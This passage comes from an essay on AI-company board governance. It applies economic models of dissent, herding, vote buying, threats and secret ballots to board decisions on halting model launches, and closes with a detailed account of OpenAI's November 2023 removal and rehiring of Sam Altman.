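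This is the opposite of what happened to newer members at the Fed, perhaps because the audiences differed. Investors and regulators in China could see a dissent soon after the vote and give the director credit for it, especially if the company later got into trouble. Outsiders couldn't read the Fed's transcripts for five years, but a newcomer who dissented had to face Greenspan again within weeks. A dissenter on a confidential AI board also has to face colleagues, and nobody outside the board sees the dissent.

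Public dissent may hurt directors' careers in China too. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that dissenters were more likely to leave the market for directorships altogether. Dissent was not random in either study, so both results partly reflect what kind of director dissents and at what kind of company. Ma and Khanna also found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, or shortly before they or the chair left.

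People apparently find it hard to oppose whoever gave them their job. At Anthropic, the trust elects four of the directors, which should make it easier for those directors to oppose the chief executive. But the trustees can reward a director's independence only if they know how that director voted, so they should have access to votes that are kept from the public.

### Waiting for someone else to move

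Directors may keep a chief executive whom they all want to replace because they fear a later deadlock, as in Donaldson and colleagues' model, or because nobody wants to move first. In the model in Vincent Warther's *Board Effectiveness and Board Dissent* (1998), management can eject directors who oppose it, so directors hesitate to vote against management even when they have doubts. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (2018), by Thomas Chemmanur and Viktar Fedaseyeu, shows that a board may keep an incompetent chief executive even when most directors have private evidence of the incompetence, because they fail to coordinate.

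Suppose a board of five needs three votes to remove a chief executive who is bad at the job. Each director has a 0.7 probability of having privately realised this. A director who votes for removal and is outvoted suffers a personal loss, perhaps of the board seat, as large as the benefit of getting a better chief executive. Whether voting for removal makes sense depends on how the director expects colleagues who have reached the same conclusion to vote.

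| What like-minded colleagues do | Chance that the director's vote decides | Chance of voting for removal and losing |
|---|---|---|
| All vote for removal | 26% | 8% |
| Each votes for removal half the time | 31% | 56% |
| None votes for removal | 0% | 100% |

Voting for removal is worthwhile for a director only if the chance of deciding the vote exceeds the chance of losing it. The outcome therefore depends on what directors expect of one another, even when the directors and their opinions are the same. If they expect candour, each does better by being candid, and the board removes the chief executive 84 percent of the time. If they expect silence, each does better by staying silent, and the chief executive always keeps the job.

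The same trap can keep a board from stopping a launch that the chief executive wants. It is worse when the board's proceedings are confidential, because members can't consult a published record to see who shares their doubts. They have to sound one another out in private, as four OpenAI directors did before they removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and the first to raise the subject risks confiding in a colleague who tells the chief executive.

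A board could avoid this risk with a sealed poll. Each member tells a trusted secretary whether they would support a halt, and the secretary announces only whether at least three would. In the example, everyone with doubts could then say so, because a member who turned out to be in the minority would face no consequences. This works only if the secretary's job does not depend on the chief executive.

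### Who votes first

When members vote one after another, the early votes influence the later ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve new drugs, although their votes don't bind the agency. Members used to vote aloud in turn. The FDA moved to simultaneous voting in 2007 and 2008 because it was concerned that members were following earlier votes. Members now usually press a button at the same time. The agency then reads out each vote by name, and members explain their reasons.

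In *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord (2018) found evidence that when committees voted sequentially, as they used to, experts followed those who had voted before them. The size of the effect is hard to establish because members discussed the drug in public before voting, under both the old and new voting procedures, so a late voter may have been following an argument rather than a vote.

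Following others can be reasonable and still do damage. In a simple example, five members vote in turn on whether a model is dangerous. Both answers are equally likely at first, each member's own reading of the evidence is right 70 percent of the time, and nobody speaks before voting. If the first two members give the same answer, the third should join them even if the third's own evidence points the other way, because two readings outweigh one. The fourth and fifth should do the same.

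| | Members vote at once | Members vote in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 84% | 82% |
| Vote is unanimous | 17% | 58% |
| Unanimous vote is wrong | 1.4% | 16% |

Voting in turn makes a board of five only slightly less accurate, though it lowers the accuracy of a board of nine from 90 to 84 percent. The main harm is that unanimous votes become less reliable. On a board of five, a unanimous answer is almost certainly right when members vote at the same time, but about one in six is wrong when they vote in turn, because three of the five votes add no information. An executive who hears that the board cleared a model by five votes to none will probably be too confident in the result.

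The influence is probably greater when the chair goes first. As chair, Greenspan opened the discussion of what to do about interest rates, and the other members then responded. In capital cases, the Sanhedrin heard its junior judges first. An AI board can go further with almost no extra effort by having members write down a provisional vote and a reason before the meeting, then reveal them at the same time. The meeting can still be confidential, and members can still change their minds.

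### Should an AI board publish its votes?

Publishing votes might make members more or less willing to dissent, and theory supports both. Gilat Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, models members who want outsiders to think they are capable. A member can earn credit for voting against the expected answer if votes are public, but not if they are secret, because outsiders can't tell who did so. In secret votes, members lean towards the outcome the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, members vote against it more often in secret than in public.

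On an AI board, secrecy would then strengthen the bias of the voting rule in its charter. In the running example of a five-member board, suppose secrecy makes each member 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the outcome the rule favours. If a halt needs four votes, the share of dangerous models the board stops falls from 53 to 34 percent. If a release needs four votes, the board stops nearly all dangerous models, but the share of safe models it also stops rises from 26 to 47 percent. The 10-point figure is invented, but a confidential board has more reason than a public one to avoid extreme voting thresholds. Levy also finds that secrecy combined with the right voting rule can produce better decisions than openness.

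Bauke Visser and Otto Swank (2007) put more weight on conformity in *On Committees of Experts*. Capable experts should usually read the same evidence the same way, so open disagreement suggests somebody on the committee is not very capable. Members who care about their reputations therefore present a united front, even if they disagreed in private. They also become too inclined to make unconventional decisions, because outsiders assume a committee would make one only if its members had strong evidence and agreed about it.

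At a company that releases models every few months, a halt is an unconventional decision. A board that announced its halts might be a little too eager to order them, because it would get credit for them. Keeping halts confidential removes that incentive, but members still face the ordinary pressure to go along with management.

The two theories differ partly in what they assume members know about their own expertise. Hansen and colleagues explain that when others are watching, people who are unsure of their expertise tend to conform, while people who are confident in it tend to exaggerate their differences. Most AI boards have both kinds of members. If the vote is public, a retired general or a bank executive who has to judge a biology evaluation may follow the specialists more closely, while a machine learning professor may become more outspoken. Publishing votes could therefore lead to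 more visible dissent but fewer independent opinions.

The Bank of England's solution is to publish names and votes with the decision, and transcripts of the policy meetings eight years later. The delay came from a 2014 review by Warsh, now the Fed chair, who also recommended keeping the earlier, exploratory discussions off the published record. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Ellen Meade, co-author of the study of the Fed's transcripts, expects Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed too.

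An AI board could not copy this timetable exactly, because publishing a vote on an unreleased model can reveal trade secrets or a security weakness. It could instead record each member's vote and written reasons, show them immediately to whoever appoints the members and to the attorneys general who supervise the company's mission, and publish them a year or two after the model is released or abandoned. This would give members an informed audience and a reason to prepare, while keeping their discussion private. The delay would also make it harder for anyone who wants to reverse a three-to-two vote to find out which members to persuade.

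## How can outsiders break up a majority?

The *margin of safety* of a decision is the smallest number of supporters who must switch sides to overturn it. If A, B and C outvote D and E to halt a launch, the margin is one, so anyone who wants the launch to go ahead needs to change only one member's mind. If all five had voted for the halt, the margin would be three.

A halt's margin, the number of supporters outsiders must win over to end it, depends on the voting rule. Suppose *s* members of a board of *n* support a halt. If the halt lapses unless *k* members vote to renew it, its margin is *s* − *k* + 1. If it stands until *r* members vote to lift it, its margin is *r* − (*n* − *s*). On a board of five under majority rule, both formulas give the same answer. If the threshold is four votes instead, a halt that all five members support has a margin of two under the renewal rule and four under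 the lifting rule.

The table below assumes majority rule. Its last column also assumes that each supporter of the halt has an independent 20 percent chance of giving way to pressure, and that opponents never change sides.

| Vote for the halt | Margin of safety | Chance that the halt survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 1 | 51% |
| 4–1 | 2 | 82% |
| 5–0 | 3 | 94% |
| 4–3 | 1 | 41% |
| 7–0 | 4 | 97% |
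| 5–4 | 1 | 33% |
| 9–0 | 5 | 98% |

A bare majority is less secure on a larger board, because an outsider needs only one supporter to switch and has more of them to try. A wide majority is much safer, but only if members give way independently. If a single threat sways either every supporter or none, and has a 20 percent chance of working, every halt in the table has an 80 percent chance of surviving, whatever the size of its majority.

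The recorded vote can also overstate the margin. Members of the Fed's committee often vote for decisions they disagree with, and an AI board's unanimous vote to halt may include two members who would welcome a reason to change sides. Outsiders could then reverse the halt by persuading one more member instead of three. A vote to launch needs almost no margin, because a launch is so hard to undo.

### Why an outsider may pay for extra votes

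Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed in *Buying Supermajorities* that when a rival gets the last chance to respond, paying for more votes than a proposal needs is often cheaper than paying for just enough.

Suppose a philanthropist wants a board of five to halt a model, and an investor will offer favours worth up to 100 points to get it launched. The members don't mind either way, and the investor makes the last offer. If the philanthropist rewards three members, the investor needs to win over only one of them, so each must get 100 points, for a total of 300. If the philanthropist rewards four, the investor needs two of them, so 50 points each is enough and the total falls to 200. If the philanthropist rewards all five, the investor needs three, and the total falls to about 167.

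Fehrler and Schneider (2021) tested the model with real players in *Buying supermajorities in the lab* and found that lobbyists did buy oversized majorities. The theory requires both outsiders to see how each member votes, because they pay for votes, not results.

The number of points needed to defend a halt depends on the voting threshold. If a halt requires all five votes, the investor can break it by winning over one member, and defending it takes 500 points. If it requires only two votes and all five members support it, the investor must win over four of them, and defending it takes 125 points. A low threshold therefore makes a halt both easier to reach and harder for outsiders to undo.

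On an AI board, the side that wants to launch usually moves last, because it can reopen a halt at every meeting. The side that wants a halt then moves first, and members' own convictions give it only limited help. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, study members who care about the outcome and agree with the side that moves first. On a board of three, that side needs 1.5 times its rival's lobbying budget if the members barely care. It needs less if they care more, but never less than its rival's budget.

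The rival can break up the majority by making offers to all three members when it needs only two. If each member expects the other two to accept, none can save the decision alone, so each may as well take the offer. Le Breton and colleagues deliberately assume this worst case, and members who trusted one another to refuse could do better.

### Offers that pay for the deciding vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004; journal version 2007) works out how far an outsider can exploit this weakness. In the original example, a property developer wants to buy a green from three neighbours, but the same offer would work on an AI board. Suppose all five members oppose a launch, and each would count it as a loss of 100 points. The chief executive promises each member a favour worth 1 point for supporting the launch, plus another 100 points if that member's vote decides the outcome.

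If at most one colleague supports the launch, it fails however a member votes, and if three or four do, it goes ahead anyway. In either case, the member gains 1 point by supporting it. If exactly two colleagues support the launch, the member's vote decides the outcome. Supporting it then brings a loss of 100 points but favours worth 101, a net gain of 1 point.

Each member does better by supporting the launch in every case, so all five support it. No single vote decides the outcome, and the chief executive pays 5 points for a decision that leaves the members 500 points worse off. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because each member would still gain by breaking a promise to resist. A single person with sole authority over launches would have demanded 100 points, so the board is easier to corrupt here than an individual.

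Executives are unlikely to put such an offer in writing, but they can hint that they will look after anyone who casts a difficult deciding vote. Dal Bó suggests that cheap capture may help explain why some American interest groups have received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on politics.

Much simpler offers can also be cheap. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models an outsider who wants a proposal passed and can pay members only for their own votes. Each member would lose between 0 and 100 points if the proposal passed, and only that member knows how much. On a board of three that needs two votes, an outsider who approaches two members must offer each 100 points to be certain of winning, or 200 in total, because both votes are decisive. Approaching all three costs only about 89 points in total.

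When three members have offers, each compares the favour with their loss multiplied by the chance of casting the deciding vote. Resistance is strongest when members who would lose less than 67 points accept and the others refuse. A member who would lose 67 points has a 44 percent chance of deciding the vote, so their expected loss is just under 30 points. If the favour is worth slightly more than that, there is no outcome in which the members hold out.

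The next table applies all three models to a five-member board that decides by majority rule. The members are indifferent in the Groseclose and Snyder column, would lose between 0 and 100 points in the Louis-Sidois and Musolff column, and would lose exactly 100 in the Dal Bó column.

| Members who get an offer | Groseclose and Snyder: a rival with 100 points responds | Louis-Sidois and Musolff: payment for own vote | Dal Bó: extra payment for the deciding vote |
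|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 303 |
| 4 | 200 | 127 | 4 |
| 5 | 167 | 104 | 5 |

The most expensive plan in every column is to approach only the three members whose votes the proposal needs. Louis-Sidois and Musolff point out that a chief executive can win over a board with small favours if directors expect the decision to pass anyway. A lopsided vote for a launch is therefore weak evidence that the members wanted it.

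### What secrecy and unanimity change

In Dal Bó's analysis, the outsider can win for almost nothing only when they see every vote and keep their promises. The members must also care about the outcome but not about how they themselves vote, and be unable to make binding agreements with one another. Relaxing these conditions raises the price of getting the board to approve a launch that all five members oppose.

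| Condition | Approximate cost in points |
|---|---|
| The outsider can pay extra for the deciding vote | 5 |
| The same, but voting for the launch costs each member 20 points in conscience or reputation | 105 |
| Payments cannot depend on colleagues' votes | 300 |
| A launch needs all five votes | 500 |

Requiring unanimity for a launch protects the board because every vote for the launch is then decisive. If a halt needs all five votes instead, a launch needs only one supporter, and the cheap offer works as well as before. Requiring unanimity for a launch also leads to many more false alarms, so Dal Bó considers a more flexible defence in which members hear the outsider's offers and then vote secretly on whether to require unanimity this time. If three of the five can adopt the stricter rule, the outsider has to spend about 300 points. If any one member can adopt it, the outsider has to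 spend 500, but every member can then veto any launch.

Secret ballots prevent the outsider from paying extra for a deciding vote. They also prevent anyone else from holding individual members to account, so Dal Bó compares the two effects. Suppose each member would lose 100 points from a bad launch and another 20 if the people who appoint directors blamed them for it. With public votes, the outsider can win for about 100 points. With secret votes, the appointers blame the whole board for a bad launch, and winning costs about 360. If the blame is worth 150 points or more, secrecy no longer makes a difference to the outsider's cost. Public votes are then better, because appointers can see which members to replace.

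Secret voting protects a board from pressure only if the person applying the pressure can't see the votes. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei sit on the boards that oversee them, so they presumably learn how their colleagues vote on most matters, while the public does not. This is the worst case in Dal Bó's model, because insiders can reward individual votes and nobody outside can object to them. A sealed ballot would help, as would showing the votes to whoever appoints the members.

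Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that voting in turn, rather than simultaneously, makes a small committee more expensive to capture and a large one cheaper. This is a reason for a board of five to vote in turn, but the risk that members will simply follow whoever votes first probably outweighs it.

### Threats cost less than bribes

An outsider seldom has to carry out a threat that works, whereas a successful bribe has to be paid. In the model in *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003), officials who want to be re-elected would always choose good policies if left alone. Once pressure groups can harass them, even honest and able officials choose good policies only in some circumstances.

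Suppose a director values a correct halt at 10, 40 or 90 points, depending on how serious the danger looks. An investor threatens a lawsuit that would take up the director's time and damage their reputation, a loss of 50 points. The director now supports a halt only in the most serious case. If the company's insurance and lawyers reduce that loss to 30 points, the director supports a halt in the middle case too.

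Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest making it more expensive to pressure officials and more rewarding to hold public office. Higher rewards would strengthen an AI board only if the people who decide on reappointment want good safety decisions. If the chief executive has a say in reappointment, a generous fee gives directors more to lose by opposing a launch.

Outsiders can also combine threats with rewards. A director who would lose 100 points from a bad launch should refuse a favour worth 35 points, but might accept it if refusing meant losing another 70. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), named after the Colombian drug cartels' offer of "silver or lead", analyses this combination. Outsiders may seldom need to carry out their threats. In one of the paper's examples, the guerrilla group FARC demanded in 2002 that 463 Colombian mayors resign. Two months later, it had killed two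 mayors and 222 had resigned.

Dal Bó and colleagues treat legal harassment and smear campaigns as milder versions of the same method, which are more plausible threats to an AI director. They also affect who is willing to serve. If a seat is worth 300 points a year and its holder can expect 80 points of harassment, people with alternatives worth more than 220 will turn it down. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that legal immunity can therefore sometimes improve the quality of officials, although it also protects the guilty.

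An honest official may give in for unselfish reasons. Dal Bó and colleagues note that officials may fear that a scandal would lead to their replacement by someone with different aims. A cautious director could likewise accept one risky launch to keep a vote on the next model.

### Why a majority can collapse at once

A member's willingness to resist pressure depends on what they expect colleagues to do. Suppose all five members of a board support a halt, and each would lose 100 points if it were overturned. Before the board votes again next week, investors threaten a 40-point penalty for anyone who defends the halt and loses.

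If a member thinks each colleague has a 50 percent chance of standing firm, the member's vote for the halt has a 38 percent chance of saving it and a 31 percent chance of being on the losing side. The expected gain is 38 points and the expected cost is 13, so the member stands firm. If the member thinks each colleague's chance is only 20 percent, the expected gain falls to 15 points and the expected cost rises to 33, so the member gives way. The member switches from giving way to standing firm when that chance reaches about 30 percent. If investors raise the penalty for being on the losing side to 100 points, this threshold rises to 46 percent.

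A rumour that lowers expectations from 40 to 20 percent can turn a 5–0 vote for the halt into a 5–0 vote against it, even though nobody has changed their mind about the model. The same trap can keep directors from removing a bad chief executive, but here it undoes a decision the board has already made.

Outsiders therefore benefit from looking as if they have already won. They can gain a similar advantage by approaching members one at a time. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2019) models a leader who pays for votes up front. In the model, the leader fully compensates the first members approached, each of whom is indispensable, but pays almost nothing to later ones, who are dispensable.

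Suppose a chief executive would gain 150 points from a launch and each of five board members would lose 100. The chief executive needs three votes and can offer members points for them, but asks each member only once. If the first member refuses, the chief executive will need three of the remaining four votes. Those would require giving up 200 points, more than the launch is worth, so the plan fails. The first member can therefore demand 100. After that, the second member knows that refusing would not stop the launch, because the chief executive could still get two votes from the remaining three members for 100 points. The second member therefore accepts almost nothing, and so does the third.

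So the first member to give way does most of the damage to the majority. A board could ask members to tell all their colleagues about any approach from an outsider on the day it happens, so that nobody has to guess who has already given way. A sealed poll before the second vote would also show whether a majority still supports the halt.

### Which pressures would reach an AI board?

Outsiders can put pressure on individual members of an AI board without bribing them. A customer or supplier of the developer might also do business with a director's own company, such as Vas Narasimhan's Novartis, which could give it leverage over that director. A university or other employer could ask a member to choose between the board and their main work. Plaintiffs could name particular directors in a lawsuit. Secret ballots offer some protection, because outsiders need to know or guess how members voted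 to decide whom to pressure.

People outside the board can also put pressure on the whole company. Employees can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, and an investor can hold back money it has promised. A chip supplier can delay the company's orders, and a government can cancel contracts or open an investigation. Secret ballots don't protect against this pressure, because these outsiders only need to see whether the model launches. A wide margin doesn't help either, because the same threat reaches every member at once.

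Pressure on the company can also change which decision is right. Suppose a halt would reduce risk by 60 points, but the resulting departures of safety researchers would raise it by 80. A board member who cares only about safety should lift the halt. The threat of departures works because the member cares about the mission, and neither personal courage nor legal protection would change that calculation.

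The board can still ask whether the outsider would carry out the threat. Investors who withhold money from the company lower the value of their own shares, and a supplier that turns away a large customer loses the revenue. Employees' threat to leave over a one-month delay is less believable if they would forfeit valuable stock and the delay would end before they had found new jobs. The board should judge what each outsider would gain by carrying out the threat after the halt has begun, when it is too late to prevent it.

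Government pressure on a board may be legitimate. For instance, a letter from one of the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's mission could strengthen a cautious majority. Rivals and campaigners could also press a board to halt a safe AI system. The models above apply to pressure for or against a launch, although supporters of a launch usually have more money.

### Presidents and the Federal Reserve

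Pressure on central banks is far better documented. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched American presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon accounted for 160 of them and Bill Clinton for six.

A president may call the Fed's chair for advice during a recession, so contact alone doesn't show pressure. Drechsel therefore built the analysis around late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the next year's election. Nixon and the chair, Arthur Burns, were in contact 17 times in each of the last two quarters of that year. Drechsel used a statistical model to identify pressure as unexpected increases in contact that came with lower interest rates and higher prices, and assumed that such pressure was the main reason contact increased in late 1971.

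Ten extra contacts in a quarter cut interest rates by about one percentage point at first and raised the price level by about 4 percent after several years. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7 percent over a decade. Drechsel found little sign that the pressure increased output to produce the boom presidents wanted, and no effect on unemployment.

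The model assumes that pressure lowers rates and raises prices, so the findings are limited to the size and persistence of the inflation and the lack of growth. The results were similar when Drechsel also used Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s, but estimates of how much pressure presidents exerted are very uncertain outside the 1960s and 1970s.

Ninety-two percent of the contacts were with the chair. This makes sense if the committee usually follows the chair, as the Fed's has done. An outsider may then be able to overturn a decision backed by twelve votes by persuading only the chair.

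Public pressure seems to have smaller effects, at least on what traders expect. Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Quantifying Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used three language models to find politicians' public remarks about the Fed in Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025. A call for lower rates reduced expected rates over the next three months by about one hundredth of a percentage point, equivalent to raising the chance of a quarter-point cut at the next meeting by about four percentage points. Only presidents' remarks had a detectable effect, not those of treasury secretaries or members of Congress. Calls for higher rates had no detectable effect.

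The effect was larger under other presidents than under Donald Trump. Baretti and colleagues also review earlier work on Trump. Bianchi and co-authors (2023) found that his first-term tweets about monetary policy lowered expected interest rates, while share prices rose and the dollar fell. Preliminary work on his second term by Frankovic and Karau (2026) also finds lower expected short-term rates, but share prices fell, and gold and expected market volatility rose. Investors apparently still expected the Fed to yield somewhat, but now saw that as a risk to the economy.

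Drechsel finds that inflation expectations respond strongly to pressure, though after a long delay, while Baretti and colleagues find no reaction in market prices. The difference may come from the period, because the strongest pressure in Drechsel's data predates 1988. It may also come from the method, since a slow response would not show up in a study of daily price changes.

None of these studies shows whether pressure changed any particular member's vote. Expected rates could fall slightly because traders think one member will switch, or because they expect the president to appoint a more compliant chair. In January 2025 Trump said he would "demand that interest rates drop immediately", as EconoFact reports, and the Fed did cut rates that December. Members may have voted for the cut because of the president, the economic data, or both. At least one governor, Lisa Cook, was not following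 the president's wishes by October 2026, when she dissented in favour of a rate rise.

To detect a changed vote, researchers would need to know how each member meant to vote before the pressure began and who then contacted them. Drechsel could count presidents' contacts only because a National Archives employee logs the president's day minute by minute. An AI board could keep a similar log of every time an outsider contacts a member about a pending decision. If members also wrote down provisional votes, whoever appoints them could see who changed sides after being contacted and ask them why.

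## Why was the OpenAI board's decision of November 2023 reversed?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to rehire him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. This is the most public case of outsiders overturning a decision by an AI developer's board. It is also unusually well documented. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later sued the company and Altman, and the 2026 trial brought out private messages and sworn testimony from most of the people involved.

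The testimony needs some caution because witnesses were describing events from more than two years earlier, and some had a lot of money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead the firing as OpenAI's chief scientist, valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to fire Altman.

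### How four directors came to be a majority

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three had left by that summer: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who also sat on Microsoft's board; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. The six remaining directors were Altman, Sutskever, company president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They could not agree on successors for the three who had left.

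Firing Altman would have taken five votes on a full board of nine. With six directors, it took four, and exactly four were in favour. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that this was not feasible until directors' departures left a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The four were not close allies. Sutskever said he had rarely dealt with Toner and McCauley that year. He had at one point supported removing Toner from the board or asking her to leave, after she published an article in October that he remembered as praising Anthropic.

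Sutskever and the three outside directors talked in secret for weeks, according to *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. At the directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those three, as a disappearing email, because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted he had not checked several of her accounts with the colleagues involved.

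### Was safety the reason?

Toner testified that the board fired Altman over a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than a single act (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, live trial coverage, The Verge). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, and said the directors doubted they "could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

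The official account is that the board did not fire Altman over safety. After his return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the decision resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner had told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

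Testimony at the trial complicated this account. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo described a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo, but he later said he had known of it only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. McCauley worried about weak oversight because the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Zilis testified that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened.

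Most of these accounts are compatible. The directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, and a board that gets its test results from the chief executive's staff can't judge safety without trusting him. Safety was therefore an indirect reason for some of them to fire him, though they do not seem to have acted over the danger of any particular model. Safety was probably not a reason for Murati, who described her own concerns as "completely management related".

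### From Thursday to Tuesday

Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the four directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November firing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board, leaving themselves as its only members. WilmerHale found that they had not warned any of the company's key stakeholders, held a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond.

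The public announcement on Friday gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples (OpenAI (2023)). Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, at first accepted the change, saying it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien (2023)).

OpenAI's own staff reacted worse. The directors had expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he quit that day, and three others left within hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". At one meeting, Murati and other executives said they would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

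Over the weekend the directors came under pressure to resign and began to disagree among themselves. A company lawyer warned them that they would breach their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart, which Toner saw as an attempt to intimidate them (Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman. Sutskever remembers Toner answering that even its collapse would be consistent with the mission, and he firmly disagreed.

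Sutskever also remembered a call with Anthropic's leaders, on the Saturday or Sunday, about a merger that would put them in charge of the combined company. He did not know which side had proposed the merger. He opposed it, and remembered Toner as the director most in favour. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Accounts differ on whether the board was willing to take Altman back on Sunday. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on a "configuration", apparently for his return, and that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Murati replied that the directors were convinced he had to go. The board then issued a statement calling his removal the "only path" to defend the mission, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. D'Angelo may have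 been exploring a deal that the other directors had not accepted, or the board may have been willing to take Altman back only on terms he refused.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. The same day, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on Murati's later account of the crisis. Murati was the first to sign the letter.

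Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that he was now threatening to quit unless the board he sat on resigned. CTech reported that he had stayed off the internet during the weekend and had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. At the trial, he said he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

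Shear, whom the directors had chosen on Sunday, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Later that month, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Altman testified that the outgoing board itself rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider.

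### Would a different voting rule have saved the decision?

Sutskever's switch was not enough to reverse the decision. The four directors who removed Altman and Brockman from the board had started with a four-to-two majority, but the removals left only those four on the board. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three still outnumbered him. An ordinary majority of four is three, so at least two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner also had to agree before the board could rehire Altman.

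The table gives the firing's margin of safety, meaning the number of directors who would have had to switch sides to bring Altman back. It counts Altman and Brockman as opponents of the firing and, except in the second row, assumes that they lose their seats.

| Board | Vote to fire | Split among those who remain | Switches needed, majority rule | Switches needed, two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
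| The actual six | 4–2 | 4–0 | 3 | 3 |
| Six, with Altman and Brockman keeping their seats | 4–2 | 4–2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nine, bare majority | 5–4 | 5–2 | 2 | Altman is never fired |
| Nine, wider majority | 6–3 | 6–1 | 3 | 4 |

A two-thirds rule would have changed nothing. Four votes are exactly two thirds of a six-member board, and on a four-member board a two-thirds rule and a simple majority both require three votes. A rule that counted empty seats would have mattered more, because four votes are not a majority of nine seats.

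A board of nine would probably not have fired Altman. If Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis had stayed on the board, at least one of them would have had to join the four who voted to fire him. Hoffman had ties to Microsoft, and Hurd later helped with the effort that ended in Altman's return, for which Altman thanked him. Zilis seems the most likely fifth vote, since she had objected when the company launched ChatGPT without telling the board, but she also sent Altman a message of support after the firing. Even if the board had voted five to four to fire him, the decision would have been easier to reverse, because only two members would have had to change sides instead of three.

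Sutskever's change of mind still did more damage than the count suggests. He had written the case against Altman and was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, so the other three had to defend evidence that its author no longer supported. Early on Monday, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning, and she gave Sutskever's signature as her reason for thinking so. However, if Altman's texts are accurate, D'Angelo was already discussing terms for Altman's return on Sunday, before Sutskever switched sides, so the switch probably hastened the reversal rather than starting it.

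### Reasons, allies and somewhere else to go

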